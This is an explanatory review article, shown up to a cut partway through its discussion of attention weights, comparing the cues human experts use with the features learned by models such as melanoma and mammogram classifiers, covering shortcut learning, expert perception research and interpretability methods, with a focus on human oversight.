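# Do human experts and trained models use the same features, and does it matter for oversight?

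## What does it mean for an expert and a model to use the same features?

Machine-learning models now read medical scans, label photographs and check computer code, and in many of these jobs a human specialist does the same work or signs off on the result. Expert and model often give the same answer, but they may rely on different evidence. A radiologist may call a shadow on a scan cancer because of its ragged edge. A model may do so because the shadow is bright, or because of something unrelated to disease in the corner of the image. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists all study this difference, which matters in practice because hospitals, companies and regulators often count on a person to catch a model's mistakes.

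In a clear case from dermatology, Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a neural network for recognising melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The network was approved in Europe as a medical device and had been trained on more than 120,000 close-up photographs of skin growths with their diagnoses. To test the effect of gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin, the researchers photographed 130 growths (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without the ink. They then made a third set by cropping the ink out of the marked photographs.

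On unmarked skin, the network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas and raised false alarms on 17 of the 107 benign moles. With ink in the picture, it caught all 23 melanomas, but false alarms rose to 58. On the cropped pictures, it caught all 23 with only 3 false alarms. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect as a 40% increase in the false positive rate. More exactly, the rate rose by 38 percentage points, from about 16% to 54%, so it more than tripled.

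The moles were the same in both sets, so the ink probably caused the difference in results. Winkler and colleagues suggest a likely explanation, which they did not establish, that markings were more common in the melanoma pictures used to train the network. It is harder to explain why the network did better on the cropped pictures than on pictures of unmarked skin. Other things around the mole may also have misled it, or the tighter framing may have helped. On framing, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* that cropping out the surrounding skin greatly changes the image a network has to work with.

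A *feature* is a property of the input that changes a person's or a model's verdict, as the ink does for this network. A *cue* is a feature that a person uses, such as the uneven border that makes a dermatologist suspicious of a mole. The ink is also a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not connected to it in the way the task's designers intended. Surgeons ink the growths they plan to remove, so the ink reflects an earlier doctor's suspicion rather than any property of the mole. The dermatologist who reads the network's score is an *overseer*, a person who must decide whether to accept, correct or reject a model's output. A *feature divergence* is a difference between the features a person and a model use on the same task, such as the dermatologist relying on the border while the network relies on the ink.

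### How a network comes by its features

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, initially random, to turn the pixels of a picture into a score. During training, a program feeds it a labelled picture, measures how far the score is from the label, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this many thousands of times with different pictures. The label records a diagnosis but not the reasons for it, so the network can learn to use any property of the pictures that helps predict the label.

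Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put this into mathematical form. They let a feature be any function f that turns an input x into a number (how furry the animal in a photograph is, say), and they write the two possible labels y as +1 and −1. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is above zero, meaning that the feature tends to point the same way as the label. A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds up the results together with a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total:

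C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w · f(x))

Training chooses weights that make this total agree with the labels. Usefulness is the only thing about a feature that enters the calculation, so "has ears" gets no head start over an equally predictive pattern that no person could name. (Their definition is wider than the one above. A function with a weight of zero still counts as a feature for them, although it changes no verdict.)

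They also showed that such patterns exist in ordinary photographs. For each picture in a standard training set, they picked a new label at random and altered the pixels very slightly so that an existing network would assign that label. To a person, the altered pictures look like the originals with the wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified normal, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. It must have learned to do this from the tiny alterations, so the patterns people overlook are real regularities in the data and not just noise.

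Training does favour some features over others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People go by shape, but the network went by position, and it did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in new places. A network whose layout applies the same filters everywhere in the picture could not have taken that shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such biases to the network's layout, the training data, the measure of error and the method of adjustment. Common training methods favour simple features. These biases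 have nothing to do with medical knowledge, and when a network learns the features a doctor uses, it does so because they happen to be predictive and easy to learn.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found signs of the same problem in a newer kind of model than the 2019 networks, one that learns from medical images and written reports together. The model seems to rely on chest drains when it looks for a collapsed lung. Drains are the treatment for a collapsed lung, so a drain mostly shows that someone has already made the diagnosis. The evidence is weaker than in the skin case. The model's performance score was 0.840 on patients with drains and 0.812 on those without (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and three of the five images that the researchers checked by eye were labelled "no drain" but had one.

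People can see ink and drains in an image, but models can also pick up signals that are not obvious to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews work on such signals in mammograms, brain scans and other images, through which a patient's age, sex or race can sway a diagnosis. Still, a model may contain such information without using it. According to *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), researchers can often identify the scanner or hospital from a model's internal numbers, but that alone does not prove that the model's verdicts depend on them. The same review warns that the scanner or hospital may also correlate with real differences in how ill the patients are. So a feature that no doctor would name may be a shortcut, or it may be a sign of disease that medicine hasn't described.

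### Four levels of agreement

People confuse "using the same features" with other kinds of agreement between an expert and a model. In the strict sense, the two use the same features if the same properties change their verdicts. Researchers test for this by altering a property and checking whether the answer changes. An expert and a model can also agree about where to look. A radiologist may circle part of a scan, and an importance map (a picture marking which parts of an input mattered to a verdict) can be made for a model. They can agree about which things are similar, for instance by picking the same odd one out of three. They can also get the same cases wrong, which is different from having the same accuracy, since accuracy measures how many mistakes each makes but not which cases they get wrong.

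An expert and a model can focus on the same part of an image and group cases the same way, yet rely on different features. Suppose a radiologist and a model read the same mammograms and both flag a lump in the left breast. The model's importance map highlights the area the radiologist circled, and both sort a set of mammograms into the same groups, lumps with lumps and calcium specks with calcium specks. But the radiologist is judging by the lump's spiky edge and the model by its brightness. Smoothing the edge in the image would therefore change the radiologist's judgment but not the model's score, while darkening the lump would lower the score without changing the radiologist's judgment.

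Whether this shows up in their mistakes depends on the patients. Suppose each of two hospitals has 20 cancers, and leave false alarms aside.

| Type of lump | First hospital | Second hospital | Radiologist | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, spiky | 12 | 16 | catches | catches |
| Bright, smooth | 4 | 0 | misses | catches |
| Faint, spiky | 4 | 0 | catches | misses |
| Faint, smooth | 0 | 4 | misses | misses |

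Suppose the same radiologist and model read scans at two hospitals. Each hospital has 20 cancer cases, and the radiologist and the model each catch 16 of them. At the first hospital, they miss different cases, so between them they find all 20. At the second, they miss the same four, and anyone comparing their errors would conclude that they work alike, even though both judge scans just as they did at the first.

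Real measures of similarity also tend to agree only weakly. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 80 vision models' existing scores on 69 measures of similarity to human or animal vision, some based on behaviour and others on brain recordings. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198, where 1 would mean that they rank the models identically. In a smaller comparison of 42 models, they found no significant link between how well a model's importance maps matched people's and any other measure, including shared errors and odd-one-out choices. With so few models and a strict statistical threshold, they could have missed a modest link. Even so, a good match on importance maps is a poor basis for assuming that a model would score well on the other measures.

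Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a model uses the same features as people. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 models to name the objects in 80 filled-in silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as people match one another's, after a correction for the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. The other 30 still reached a median of 78% of the human level. The four exceptions, all recent commercial models, show that high accuracy and human-like errors can occur together.

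### What the overseer has to do

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but what oversight should involve is less settled. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when necessary, and they succeed if harm becomes rarer or less severe. They may take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, or they may spot bad outputs and override them. In the most ambitious version, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the overseer rejects wrong outputs and trusts right ones well enough that person and system together do better than either alone.

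On this account, monitoring means looking for evidence that something is wrong. The evidence has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Some of it comes from outside the case, such as the system's stated confidence or a known mismatch between the training data and the current patients. An overseer can therefore have good grounds to reject an output without knowing which feature produced it. A dermatologist who sees a high melanoma score on a plainly harmless mole can overrule it without considering whether ink affected the score. A clinical safety officer who tracks the totals might notice that false alarms have tripled without knowing why.

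There are two conflicting intuitions about this. The first is that an overseer cannot judge what they cannot see. Makino and colleagues argue that trust in machine diagnosis depends on knowing whether machines use different features from people, because doctors' features have a physiological basis, while a network's may only correlate with the disease in its training data. In their study of mammograms, networks judging soft-tissue lesions relied on fine detail that radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists had marked as suspicious. A person checking such a diagnosis would be looking in the wrong place for the wrong thing. If this intuition is right, it is dangerous for models to use different features from people, and it makes sense to train them to use the same ones.

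The other intuition is that a second judge is useful only if they see something the first does not. In the second invented hospital, the model adds nothing to the radiologist because it misses the same four cancers. Geirhos and colleagues warn about shortcuts, but they also note that matching how humans decide is not always the goal, and that in medicine the aim may be to improve on people. Synergy in particular requires a model that is sometimes right where the overseer is wrong. On this view, training a model to use human features could remove the differences that made it worth consulting.

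Much depends on how the expert responds when the two disagree. In the first hospital, the radiologist and the model could together catch all 20 cancers only if the radiologist accepted the model's warnings about four smooth-edged lumps that look harmless by every cue the radiologist uses. A dermatologist who deferred to the melanoma network in the same way would have accepted 41 extra false alarms on inked moles.

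## Which cues do human experts use, and do they know which?

The radiologist in the two invented hospitals judged every lump by its edge. It is harder to tell which cues real experts use, partly because they often cannot explain their own verdicts. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard psychologist who studies visual search, told WBUR (2016) that radiologists, airport screeners and people who read spy-satellite pictures often describe the same experience: "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad."

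Researchers have four main ways to find out what an expert bases such a verdict on. They can show an image too briefly for the expert to search it, track the expert's eye movements, remove some of the information and see whether the verdict changes, or fit a statistical model to many of the expert's judgements. Removing information is the most direct test of which cues the expert uses. Eye tracking shows only where an expert looks, and a statistical model identifies properties that correlate with the expert's verdicts but may not cause them.

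### Chess masters and chunks

In a classic study of chess, Chase and Simon (1973) asked why a master who sees a position from a real game for a few seconds can put most of the pieces back in place, while weaker players cannot. When the same number of pieces stood at random on the board, masters did no better than weaker players, so the difference was not simply better memory. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see pieces in familiar groups, or *chunks*, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. Short-term memory holds about five chunks, so a master who remembers 20 pieces is remembering about five groups of four, while for a beginner nearly every piece is a separate chunk.

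Later work changed the theory without overturning it. Chase and Simon had timed players as they rebuilt a position, and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk. *Expert Chess Memory*, a replication with different equipment, supported the two-second rule but found that masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 study. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* found that masters also resist distraction fairly well. This is hard to explain if they hold the chunks in short-term memory, which a second task should disrupt. When researchers pooled many experiments, they found that strong players had some advantage even on random boards.

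A cue can be an arrangement as well as a single item. Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, tested this by turning chest X-rays upside down, which keeps every detail but makes the arrangement unfamiliar. They showed the X-rays for 200 milliseconds to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students. The radiologists were better at spotting abnormal X-rays when the images were upright, and with 500 milliseconds they improved only on the upright images. The students were guessing with both upright and inverted images.

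In a second experiment, the researchers marked a spot in advance and asked whether the tissue there was a nodule (a small round growth). The radiologists still beat the students, but turning the image over no longer made a difference. So the same radiologists seem to use the layout of the whole chest for one question and the look of a small patch for another.

### Half a second with a mammogram

Experiments with such brief glimpses go back to 1975, when Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine found that radiologists could notice more than 70% of abnormalities in X-rays after 200 milliseconds. Researchers usually score these experiments with d′ ("d-prime"), which separates skill from a general readiness to call things abnormal:

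d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a reader calls abnormal, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal images that the reader calls abnormal. The function z turns each rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and the score is the difference between the two positions. Someone who guesses scores 0. A reader who catches 69% of abnormal images and raises false alarms on 31% of normal ones scores about 1, as Kundel and Nodine's radiologists did. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) reports that radiologists with unlimited time scored 2.5.

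Psychologists use the word *gist* for what people take in from an image at a glimpse. Evans, Haygood and colleagues investigated what the gist of a cancer consists of in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*. They showed radiologists mammograms for half a second and varied what the images contained. Between nine and 15 radiologists took part in each experiment. The table gives their scores for telling each kind of image from normal ones.

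| What the radiologists saw | d′ |
|---|---|
| Both breasts, unaltered | 1.06 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse detail only | 0.26 |
| One breast, containing the cancer | 1.16 |
| The opposite breast, with no visible cancer | 0.59 |
| A patch of about an eighth of a breast, with no visible cancer | 0.33 to 0.40 |

When the radiologists tried to mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast, they did no better than chance. Yet they could tell that something was wrong, and could do so to some extent even from tissue with no visible cancer.

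Two obvious explanations fail. The radiologists did not need to compare the left breast with the right, since they could do the task with only one (although mismatched pairs from two different women did lower their scores). Nor did they seem to be judging how dense the tissue was, which is a known risk factor for cancer. Their ratings had almost no correlation with other radiologists' ratings of density, though Evans and colleagues concede that a larger experiment might find a link. What remains is something in the fine texture of the tissue. (Makino and colleagues used similar filtering to compare radiologists with networks.)

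If the signal is in the tissue and not just the tumour, it might be there before a tumour is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 readers 200 mammograms for half a second each. Some came from women with no visible signs of cancer at the time whose next screening found it. Brennan and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal image above a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The median reader scored 0.81 on visible cancers but only 0.555 on the pre-cancer images, though 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 on those.

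Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms*, found a similarly faint signal in images taken three years before a cancer was visible. Three groups of specialists who saw only these images and normal ones had a d′ of about 0.21, roughly equivalent to 54% hits and 46% false alarms. A fourth group of 18 saw both kinds mixed with images of visible cancers, as would happen in a clinic. As a whole, this group could not reliably pick out the pre-cancer images, although its six most experienced members could. Six people are too few to settle whether the signal is useful in practice.

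Filtering mammograms might make early signs of cancer easier for radiologists to detect. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms* (Raat and Evans, 2023), removing only the coarsest detail raised d′ on pre-cancer images by 0.65, with no significant change on visible cancers. But a slightly stronger filter lowered overall performance, a still stronger one helped with pre-cancer images, and the strongest lowered overall performance. Raat and Evans suggest that some bands of detail carry signal and others mostly noise. However, only 13 to 21 radiologists saw each filtered set, and the researchers also brightened the filtered images, which may account for part of the gain.

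Looking for longer does not seem to strengthen a first impression. Raat and colleagues gave 16 radiologists half a second per image and let another 11 look for as long as they liked, provided they went by gut feeling and did not search. The researchers found no consistent difference between the two groups.

The skill depends on training. In earlier experiments by Evans's group, people with no medical experience could not tell normal from abnormal mammograms at a glimpse. But people can learn a little of it without years of training. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people without medical training practised briefly on microscope images of tissue. Afterwards they could pick out abnormal tissue in half a second at rates better than chance.

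Other researchers have used statistical models to find which image features accompany a strong first impression. In *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023) averaged the ratings that 13 readers gave 4,191 mammograms after seeing each for half a second. All the readers had done well in an earlier glimpse experiment. The researchers then computed 130 statistics of brightness and texture for each whole image. A model using only these statistics separated the quarter of images with the highest ratings from the quarter with the lowest, with an AUC of 0.79. The most useful statistics included the spread and skew of the pixels' brightness, which a radiologist is unlikely to give as a reason for recalling a patient. But leaving out the middle half of the images made the model's task easier, and nobody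 changed the skew of an image to see whether the ratings would change, so these statistics are only possible cues.

### How far experts agree

All these results are averages over many readers, and individual radiologists are much less consistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 radiologists rate the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart, after viewing each one for half a second. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between readers was only 0.31, and the median agreement between a reader's own two rounds was 0.52.

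Yet when Gandomkar and colleagues averaged all 39 ratings of each image, the two rounds agreed at 0.96. The signal is therefore in the images, but any one radiologist picks it up unreliably. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k readers when ρ is the agreement between single readers:

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.31, the average of five readers has a reliability of 0.69. Averaging 39 readers raises the reliability to 0.95, close to the figure that Gandomkar and colleagues measured.

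A strong bad feeling was also more informative than its absence. On average, the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal in a session included 11 cancers and two normal images, while the 20 rated least abnormal included five cancers and four normal images. The rest were pre-cancer images. The lack of a bad feeling about a mammogram is therefore not a good reason for a radiologist to stop looking.

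Half-second ratings are an extreme test. In normal reading, radiologists agree with one another more and may also use different cues. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists rated the same 60 cases both at a glimpse and in normal reading. Gandomkar and colleagues, summarizing their earlier work on this comparison, say that the two ratings of a case need not correlate and that radiologists may overrule a first impression once they inspect the image. The readers who did best at a glimpse were not necessarily the best in normal reading.

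Eye tracking can show more agreement between experts, depending on how researchers measure it. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, analysed the gaze of five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays, as part of a project to train a model on gaze. The radiologists' gaze paths had an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, but smoothed attention maps made from the same recordings had an average similarity above 0.90 between radiologists.

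The maps leave out the order in which a radiologist looked at different areas, and they replace scattered gaze points with a smooth patch around the area of most interest. All five radiologists spent most of their time on the lungs and heart, so their maps would overlap a good deal even if they were looking for different things there. Gaze is also an imperfect guide to attention. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that attention can move faster than the eyes, so an expert's first eye movement may only confirm what the expert has already found.

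### The lens model

Low agreement could mean that experts use different cues, or that they use the same cues inconsistently. In the 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik offered a way to distinguish these explanations. In his *lens model*, a judge must infer the truth from cues instead of seeing it directly, much as light from an object reaches the eye through a lens. Some cues predict the truth better than others, and the judge may or may not give the most weight to the better ones.

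Suppose a radiologist rates 200 lumps for the likelihood of cancer, and a biopsy later settles each case. A researcher measures some cues for every lump, such as its size, its density and how spiky its edge is. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the biopsy results, and a second weighted sum that best predicts the radiologist's ratings. The lens model equation, which the psychologist Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form in 1964, ties these together:

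r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- r_a, or achievement, is the correlation between the radiologist's ratings and the truth.
- R_e is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the truth is from the listed cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how consistently the radiologist follows one weighting of the listed cues.
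- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It measures how well the radiologist's weighting matches the one that works best.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained.

The equation follows from splitting both the truth and the ratings into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so only the product of the two predicted parts and the product of the two remainders are left. If the truth and the ratings each have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of R_e and R_s, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). Each term in the equation is the correlation between the two predicted parts or the two remainders, multiplied by their standard deviations.

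If G = 0.9, R_e = 0.8, R_s = 0.7 and C = 0, the radiologist's achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. With the other values unchanged, perfect weights (G = 1) would raise it only to 0.56, while perfect consistency (R_s = 1) would raise it to 0.72. Inconsistency therefore limits this radiologist more than imperfect knowledge of the cues does.

The effect of any cue the researcher forgot to list ends up in the remainders. A radiologist who responds to an unlisted cue, such as the texture of healthy-looking tissue, would seem inconsistent, with a low R_s. If the texture predicts cancer, C would be above zero. Raising C to 0.3 in the example lifts achievement from 0.50 to about 0.63. If the texture is unrelated to cancer, its effect looks just like noise, and the researcher would have to show the radiologist the same images again to find out whether it repeats.

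The same equation works if a model's scores replace the biopsy results, and G then measures how closely the radiologist's weighting matches the model's. But G can be high even when the two rely on different cues. If spiky lumps also tend to be dense, a radiologist who goes by the edge and a model that goes by density will have similar weighted sums. To find out which cue each one uses, a researcher needs lumps that are spiky or dense but not both.

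### Can experts say which cues they use?

Experts can describe their subject in detail. Tanaka and Philibert, in *The Expertise of Perception*, describe a 1991 experiment in which birdwatchers and dog experts listed the features of various animals. Outside their own field, they listed many more features for a general kind, such as "dog", than for a particular breed. Within their field, they listed as many new features for the particular kind as for the general one, many of them visual, such as the ring around a robin's eye. But a birdwatcher who can name the eye-ring may not use it to recognise a robin in flight.

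Judgement researchers tested this by asking experts to state how much each cue mattered, often by dividing 100 points among the cues. They then compared these stated weights with weights inferred from the experts' decisions on many cases, as in the lens model. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this work in 1971 and concluded that the stated and inferred weights often differ in a consistent way. People tend to overstate the minor cues and understate their dependence on the few that account for most of what is predictable in their decisions. Experience does not necessarily help. In a small study of stockbrokers that Slovic published with two colleagues in 1972, those who had been in the business longest had the least accurate idea of their own weights.

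Experts may still have some insight into which cues they use. When two cues usually occur together, a statistical model cannot reliably show which one the expert is using, so the inferred weights may be wrong too. An expert may also mean something else by "important". For example, a doctor who always checks a patient's age may call it important even if it rarely changes the decision. In experiments by Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty around 1990, many people who had not been good at stating their inferred weights could still pick them out from a set that included other people's.

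Most of these studies gave people a short list of cues that were already measured and written down, but someone reading an image has to find the cues first. If radiologists respond to the texture of a whole breast without being able to say where the abnormality is, they are unlikely to be able to say how much weight they give that texture.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

A judgement can be good even if the judge cannot explain it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on biases, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled decisions in the field, set out to debate how far to trust such judgements and found that they largely agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert has to have had a good chance to learn those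 regularities. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the judgement is good.

An environment can meet the first condition and still involve a lot of luck. In poker, for example, the best moves improve a player's chances but still often lose. Collins, in *Expertise*, contrasts this with the stock market, where prices should already reflect any public information an investor could use as a cue. On the second condition, Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress that feedback must be immediate and accurate.

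Breast screening meets the first condition reasonably well, because mammograms contain signs of cancer, but the feedback is much worse. Evans and colleagues report that in North America about 100 of every 1,000 women screened are recalled for more tests, and about three of the 1,000 have cancer. A radiologist can learn from those tests which recalls were false alarms, but may not hear about a missed cancer until years later, if at all. On this account, a radiologist's sense that a mammogram looks bad deserves more trust than a sense that it looks fine. Gandomkar and colleagues found the same in their half-second ratings.

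### Experts as a standard for models

The features that experts use are therefore a noisy standard for judging a model, and experts can only partly report them. How well people agree with one another limits how well any model can agree with them. Researchers call this limit the *noise ceiling*. If the correlation between two radiologists' judgments is typically 0.31, a model that perfectly reproduced the average of a very large panel would correlate with one radiologist at only about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. A model that scored 0.5 against a single radiologist could look like a poor match when it was close to the best possible one.

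Averaging over more readers reduces the noise but doesn't reveal cues that experts cannot name. Suppose radiologists tell a researcher that they look for edges, lumps and calcium specks, and the researcher then finds that a model responds to the texture of tissue with no lump in it. The researcher might report that the model and the radiologists use different features, even though radiologists also respond to something in that tissue.

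## How can a model's features be found and compared with a person's?

A model is in some ways easier to study than an expert. A researcher can run it on thousands of altered versions of an image, and it does not get tired or remember the earlier ones. With some models, the researcher can also read every number inside. But the numbers aren't labeled, and the methods for interpreting them support different conclusions. The table ranks seven methods, from best to worst, by how well they support the claim that a particular feature changed the verdict.

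| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Support for "this feature changed the verdict" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or blurring information | An image and an altered copy | The change in the verdict | Strong, if only one thing was altered |
| Generated counterfactual images | An image and an image generator | A similar image with a different verdict | Strong that something in the change mattered, weaker on what |
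| Sparse autoencoders | The model's internal activity on many images | A list of separately readable components | Weak, until someone switches a component off |
| Gradient importance maps | An image and access to the model's calculations | A map of where the score is most sensitive | Weak, and only about location |
| Attention weights | Weights the model computes as it runs | A map of where the weights are highest | Weaker still |
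| Error consistency | Right and wrong answers on the same cases | One number for shared errors | None for any particular feature |
| Odd-one-out choices | Sets of three images | The share of choices that match people's | None, since there is no verdict |

### Changing the image

The simplest method is to change one property of an image, as in the photographs of moles with and without ink, and run the model again. If S(x) is the model's score for an image x, and x′ is the altered copy, the effect of the change is S(x) − S(x′). Researchers can show the same pairs of images to experts, so this method tests people and models in the same way. Müller, Thoß and colleagues describe two versions for whole regions of an image in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. Researchers can hide everything except the regions that seem important, in which case the judge should still get the answer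 right, or hide only those regions, in which case the judge should do worse.

Changing one feature at a time can mislead when either of two features is enough for the model to flag an image. Suppose a model flags any lump that is bright or spiky. If a lump is both, the model will still flag it when a researcher only darkens it or only smooths its edge, which would suggest that neither feature matters. An altered image may also look unlike anything in the training data, and the model may respond to the grey patch or blur that the researcher added. Finally, researchers can test only the features they think of.

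Generated images can reveal features that nobody thought of. A generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, gradually alters an image until the model's classification changes. People then compare the two versions and name what changed. Researchers have audited skin-disease models this way. But the generator may change several things at once, such as the colour of a mole and the skin around it, so the feature people name is a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher has to change that feature alone.

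Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used a generator in a related way. They found 70 dimensions that explained which images a network treated as similar, and people gave these dimensions labels such as "round" or "green". The generator then made pictures that scored as high as possible on one dimension, and the pictures generally fitted the labels. But in a direct comparison, the network's dimensions only approximately matched those derived from people's choices, so convincing examples can make a model's features look more human than they are.

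### Splitting up a model's internal activity

A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, and a single number often responds to a mixture of unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the mixture. It converts the list h into a longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

z = the k largest entries of W·h, with the rest set to zero

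ĥ = Wᵀ·z

Training adjusts the weights W to bring the rebuilt list ĥ as close as possible to h. Researchers hope that each entry of z will then stand for one thing a person can recognise, such as a kidney. They call these entries "features", but here an entry counts as a feature only if it reflects something in the image that changes the verdict.

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, tried this on two vision models with 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. For one of the models, ten entries recovered 87.8% of its performance at identifying anatomy. They also tested a model with random weights as a control, which showed that accurate rebuilding is not evidence that the entries mean anything. The best autoencoders rebuilt the random model's lists almost as accurately as the trained model's, explaining up to 91.5%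 of the variation, against 94.1%. But the random model's entries were of little use for identifying anatomy, with an AUC of about 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.907 for the trained model's full list.

The names also need checking. In this study, an AI model described the 100 clearest entries for each vision model, and a separate copy of the AI model picked the right description out of five for 70 entries from one vision model and 83 from the other. No clinician checked the descriptions, and the dataset left out diseased patients, so the study does not show whether the entries match the signs that radiologists use. To find out whether a verdict depends on an entry, even a correctly named one, a researcher has to set the entry to zero, put the rebuilt list back into the model and see what changes.

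### Gradient importance maps

The basic gradient map records how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A popular variant, Grad-CAM, does something similar for larger areas, using the last layer of filters in the network. Small changes can be a poor guide to large ones. If the score is already as high as it can go, a slight change to an important patch does nothing, and the patch looks unimportant. A method called Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

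E(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. First they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. Then they trained networks on shuffled labels, which left nothing real to learn. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, gave nearly the same map no matter how many weights were random, and its maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector. With Integrated Gradients, the positive and negative values were scrambled, but the outline of a photographed bird was still visible, so a person could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

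A method can pass these tests and still be unreliable. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a class of methods, including Integrated Gradients and the widely used SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. One condition for belonging to this class is that the importance values add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for the blank one. If there is only one input, its importance equals that difference, which is the same whether raising the input a little further would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once researchers have a specific question, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complicated methods.

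Another difficulty is that equally good models can use different features. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on the same bird photographs, with different random starting weights. Birdwatchers use two marks to tell the species from similar ones, and each network's map picked out only one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two networks rely on different marks, a single ranking can't be right about both, so an accurate ranking has to change when the network is retrained. A comparison between people and a single network may therefore partly reflect the network's random starting point.

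Even a perfect map would show only where the evidence is, not what it is. In the first section's example, the radiologist relied on a lump's edge and the model on the same lump's brightness, and no map could show that difference. Experts usually describe the feature in words. A birdwatcher whom Pazzani and colleagues interviewed circled a bird's legs and explained that it had "stronger and thicker legs than a lot of stuff like a warbler". A map would mark the legs without showing that their thickness mattered.

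### Attention weights

Many models calculate *attention weights* as they run. These are positive numbers, adding up to 1, that set how much each patch of an image or each word of a text contributes to the next step. They seem to show, without further analysis, what the model relied on.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models that read text. They asked whether the attention weights agreed with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, and whether different weights would have changed the model's output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, summarizes the answer to both questions as largely no. Shuffling the weights often changed the output little, and a deliberate search found very different weights that produced nearly the same output.

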